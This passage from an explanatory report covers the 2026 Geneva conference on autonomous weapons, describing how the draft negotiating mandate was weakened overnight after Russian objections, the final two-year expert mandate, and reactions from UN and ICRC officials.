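- During the conference, the campaign group behind Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number of supporters at 98. JURIST describes these as states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

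Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the relevant committee, suggested 30 days spread over 2027 and 2028.

The conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text shrank during the last night. Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but the account is specific. The pro-treaty majority first gave up the commitment to a binding protocol. At about 2 a.m. the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly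 objected to both the word "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 a.m. the word had been changed to "elaborate" and the mention had been removed.

JURIST reports that the final document gives the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

The new mandate is a small advance on earlier ones. In 2021 the parties told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). In 2023 they asked for elements of an instrument, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025), and now they have asked for the instrument itself. But because decisions require consensus, Russia and the United States each still have a veto over the text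 and its legal force.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement to hold more talks a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). She accepted that it could also be seen as a disappointment, since Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding deal in 2026. The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

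Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside this convention. Governments negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions that way, so they did not need everyone's consent. Russia and the United States joined neither. If a treaty on autonomous weapons came about the same way, Ukraine would have to decide whether to accept limits that Russia had refused.
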